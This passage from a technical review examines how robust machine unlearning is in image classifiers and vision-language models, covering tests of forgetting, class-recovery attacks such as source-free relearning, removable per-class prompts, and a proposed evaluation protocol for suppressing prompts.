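Methods that change the weights can also leave an ability in place. In *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) applied 13 such methods to a small generative model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct. The model had to forget three celebrities and still recognise seven others. The researchers asked for the person's name, asked again in different words, and asked whether the picture showed a particular person. In a further test, they put a hint before the question, which for the football manager Alex Ferguson described a veteran football coach known for leading competitive teams. The table shows the percentage of times the model failed to identify the forgotten people.

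| Method | Name | Reworded | Yes or no | Name, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7 | 17.0 | 2.0 | 10.3 |
| UNDIAL | 99.7 | 100 | 36.0 | 99.0 |
| RAZOR | 94.0 | 93.0 | 7.0 | 85.0 |
| SLUG | 95.7 | 74.7 | 11.3 | 67.3 |
| MMUnlearner | 100 | 100 | 59.0 | 100 |
| HFRU | 99.7 | 99.7 | 96.0 | 99.7 |

Rewording the question made little difference except with SLUG. The yes-or-no question exposed much more remaining knowledge. After RAZOR, the model failed to name the people it was meant to forget in 94 per cent of cases, but failed to confirm who they were in only 7 per cent.

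The correct answer to these questions was always yes, so a model that said yes to everything would seem to recognise everyone. RAZOR's model also said yes for 95 per cent of the photographs of retained people. Questions with the wrong name would show whether it recognised people or simply said yes regardless. HFRU, which retrains only the image encoder, provides more convincing evidence of forgetting. Its model said yes for 99.4 per cent of the retained people and only 4 per cent of the forgotten ones.

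The hint needs a similar check because it also helped the untouched model, whose failures fell from 22.7 to 10.3 per cent. A model given the hint might guess a famous football coach without recognising the face.

Changing the test images can matter even more than changing the question. Tan and Gong used ImageNet photographs to make CLIP forget certain dog breeds. Their own method, which changes the model's weights, cut accuracy on those breeds from 93.4 to 2.0 per cent, a relative loss of 97.9 per cent. On photographs from another collection, Oxford Pets, the same model's relative loss was only 27.2 per cent.

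Two other methods carried over much better, with losses of 85 and 88 per cent on the new photographs. But on ImageNet they had also cut accuracy on the retained breeds from 65.6 per cent to 36.0 and 9.3 per cent, so their forgetting probably carried over because it was part of wider damage. A prompt has far fewer adjustable numbers than CLIP's weights, so it may depend less on the particular photographs used to find it. Kuwana and colleagues tested each prompt only on images from the dataset they had used for the search, so their results don't show whether it does.

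### Recovering a class without its images

A stronger test is to try to bring the class back. Lin and colleagues retrained their altered models on photographs of the forgotten people, using the original model's answers as labels. Retraining on 1 per cent of the forget set, roughly a dozen photographs, undid more than 80 per cent of SLUG's forgetting. MMUnlearner's forgetting held until they used at least half of the set. Retraining on unrelated pictures restored nothing and mainly harmed recognition of the retained people.

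*Source-Free Class Relearning* describes a way to do this without any images. It requires the weights and works on ordinary image classifiers, whose last layer turns a list of features into class scores. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw random feature vectors and let the last layer classify them.
2. For each retained class, keep the vectors that the layer assigns to it most confidently, as examples of that class.
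3. Take the vectors that it assigns to the class least confidently and relabel them as the forgotten class.
4. Retrain the last layer on both sets, leaving the rest of the network alone.

The low-confidence vectors tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, and retraining creates a region there for the forgotten class, which the last layer no longer predicts. If the features of real images of that class still form a group, many of them will fall into that region, so the vectors don't have to resemble those images.

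The table gives average accuracy on the forgotten class for networks that had each forgotten one CIFAR-10 class. The last column shows results for an earlier attack that uses five real images of the class.

| Unlearning method | Before recovery | After recovery, no images | After recovery, five images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the class | 0.0 | 32.7 | 10.5 |
| Negative Gradient+ | 0.0 | 23.1 | 1.8 |
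| SCRUB | 0.0 | 33.2 | 1.4 |
| Random Label | 12.8 | 71.6 | 41.5 |
| DELETE | 0.0 | 95.2 | 75.9 |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1 | 96.2 | 70.9 |

DELETE and Bad Teacher had hidden the class while barely changing the features. The result in the first row is more surprising, because those networks had never seen the class. The procedure still raised their accuracy on it from 0 to 32.7 per cent on average, while accuracy on the other classes fell by about 3 points. Features learned from nine classes can apparently identify many images of a tenth. Accuracy on the unseen class reached 46.7 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 39.4 per cent on TinyImageNet.

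Recovery alone therefore doesn't prove that a class was only hidden. The relevant measure is how much more of the class comes back than in a network that never learned it. By this measure, SCRUB did as well as retraining on CIFAR-10, and DELETE fell short by more than 60 points.

Failing to recover a class doesn't prove that it was erased. When DELETE removed five CIFAR-100 classes at once, the recovery procedure that uses no images recovered nothing, but the attack with real images raised accuracy on those classes to 39.0 per cent.

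Against a suppressing prompt, someone with the weights doesn't need any of this, because the ordinary prompt is enough. A caller who can't change the prompt may still recover the class from the scores. The ratio of two probabilities reveals the difference between two cosines:

log(p_dog / p_cat) = (s_dog − s_cat) / τ

In the invented example used throughout, the altered prompt gives a photograph of a dog a cosine of 0.24 with "dog" and 0.25 with "cat", so the logarithm is −1. Suppose a photograph of a cat has cosines of 0.21 and 0.27 under the same prompt, so its logarithm is −6. The model labels both photographs "cat", but a caller can tell them apart by putting the dividing line at −3, and can work out where to put it from a few labelled photographs.

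This clue would disappear if the search reached its goal of a perfectly flat output for every forget-class image, but the flatness itself would then show that the image belonged to a suppressed class. Returning only labels would hide both clues.

### The names on the list

CLIP can only choose from the names it receives. A high forget error on a fixed list therefore doesn't prove that the model no longer recognises the class, only that other names on the list scored higher.

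In the same example, the altered prompt makes the model label the dog "cat", which has a cosine 0.01 higher than "dog". If the user deletes "cat" from the list, leaving "dog" and "car", the model chooses "dog" with a probability of 73 per cent. Adding a name can also reveal that the picture shows a dog. If the user added "puppy" to the original list and it had a cosine of 0.26 under the altered prompt, the model would choose it with a probability of 64 per cent.

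The search does not guarantee that the prompt suppresses "puppy", because that word was not on the list. The prompt might still suppress it, since on ImageNet30 a prompt tuned on half of the forget classes also suppressed most images from the other half.

There is some evidence, from methods that change CLIP's weights, that testing with only one list of class names can make forgetting look more thorough than it is. Tan and Gong tried to remove whole groups of dogs, such as retrievers and setters, along with every breed in them. One of the better methods cut accuracy from 76.8 to 8.3 per cent when the list contained group names, but only from 80.3 to 24.5 per cent when it contained breed names.

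### A removable prompt for each class

In *Pre-Forgettable Models*, the prompts are vectors that enter a frozen image model together with the picture, and the operator forgets a class by deleting its prompt. In training, the model sometimes receives the correct class's prompt mixed with prompts for other classes, and learns to give the right answer. When the correct prompt is missing, the model learns to spread its probability evenly, much as it does under the forget loss in prompt search.

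The researchers tested this on medical images. With one class deleted, accuracy on that class fell to 10.5 per cent for eight types of blood cell (guessing would give 12.5 per cent), 18.8 per cent for seven kinds of skin lesion (14.3 per cent) and 7.7 per cent for eleven organs (9.1 per cent). Accuracy on the retained blood cells was 97.6 per cent, compared with 98.6 per cent over all classes for a model trained without the forgetting loss.

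The operator has to plan for forgetting before training, but can then make the model forget a class immediately, without a search or any images. The paper also reports two security tests. In the first, an attack meant to reveal whether an image was in the training data almost never succeeded. In the second, the researchers kept the prompts but removed the adapters, which are small trained additions to the model's layers. Accuracy on blood cells fell to 11.7 per cent, so the prompts were useless without the adapters.

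Neither test includes the most direct attack, restoring the deleted prompt. Deletion is permanent only if the operator destroys every copy of the prompt. The adapters and the last layer also learned from images of the deleted class and stay in the model, so someone with the weights and a few labelled images might be able to train a new prompt. The relearning tests described above would be a good way to check this.

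The design would help less with CLIP. A general image model presumably can't distinguish types of blood cell well until someone trains the prompts and adapters, so deleting a prompt removes something the model needs for the task. CLIP could already recognise dogs before anyone tuned a prompt. An operator could give each class its own context vectors, as one version of CoOp does, and delete those for "dog", but CLIP would still recognise dogs when given the words "a photo of a dog".

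### A protocol for prompt-searched suppression

The table sets out tests for a suppressing prompt, using CIFAR-10 as the example, and compares them with what Kuwana and colleagues report.

| Test | What to do | In *Black-Box Forgetting* |
|---|---|---|
| Full confusion table | Count every label the model gives to each class's images | No |
| Chance level | Compare each forget class with 10 per cent accuracy | No |
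| Per-class retention | Give each retained class's accuracy before and after | Average only |
| New images | Add photographs from another dataset | Test images from the same dataset |
| New wordings | Use synonyms, broader and narrower names, longer and shorter lists | No |
| Replaced prompt | Restore the ordinary prompt and try other templates | Untouched CLIP, as a baseline |
| Recovery attempt | Try to identify forget classes from the outputs | No |
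| Several seeds | Repeat the whole search and report every run | Three runs, averages and deviations |
| Query count | State the total and what one query covers | Population and generations, but no total |

Kuwana and colleagues also vary which classes are forgotten, a useful check that the table leaves out. Other experiments cover some of the gaps, but not for searched prompts. Tan and colleagues vary the instructions, Lin and colleagues vary the questions and attempt recovery, and Tan and Gong use a second dataset. *Source-Free Class Relearning* has the best control because it compares every recovery with a network that never saw the class.

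The confusion table would show whether the wrong labels carry information. If they don't, the rows for airplane, automobile, bird and cat should look alike. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a model that guessed at random would name the right class for about 100 of them, usually between 80 and 120. A count of 20 would suggest that the labels still carry information, as would a count of 300.

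The recovery attempt should match the access users will have. If they see probabilities, the tester could fit a simple classifier that predicts the true class from the ten probabilities, using the same 16 images per class as the search, and measure its accuracy on the test images. If users can change the prompt, the tester should also search for a prompt that restores the forget classes, with the same budget as the original search.

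No retrained CLIP exists to serve as a control, but the tester could instead delete the forget classes from the list of class names. The tester would then fit the same kind of classifier to the six probabilities that unmodified CLIP returns for the retained classes. If airplanes and cats are easier to tell apart under the evolved prompt than after deletion, the search has hidden less than deletion would have.

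Each repeated search should use a new random matrix, new training images and new random draws, since any of these could make a run succeed by chance. Ten runs on CIFAR-10 would take about 20 hours at the speed Kuwana and colleagues report, and would evaluate 80,000 candidates. Researchers should report both that total and the 8,000 queries for a single run, along with any queries they used to choose the settings.
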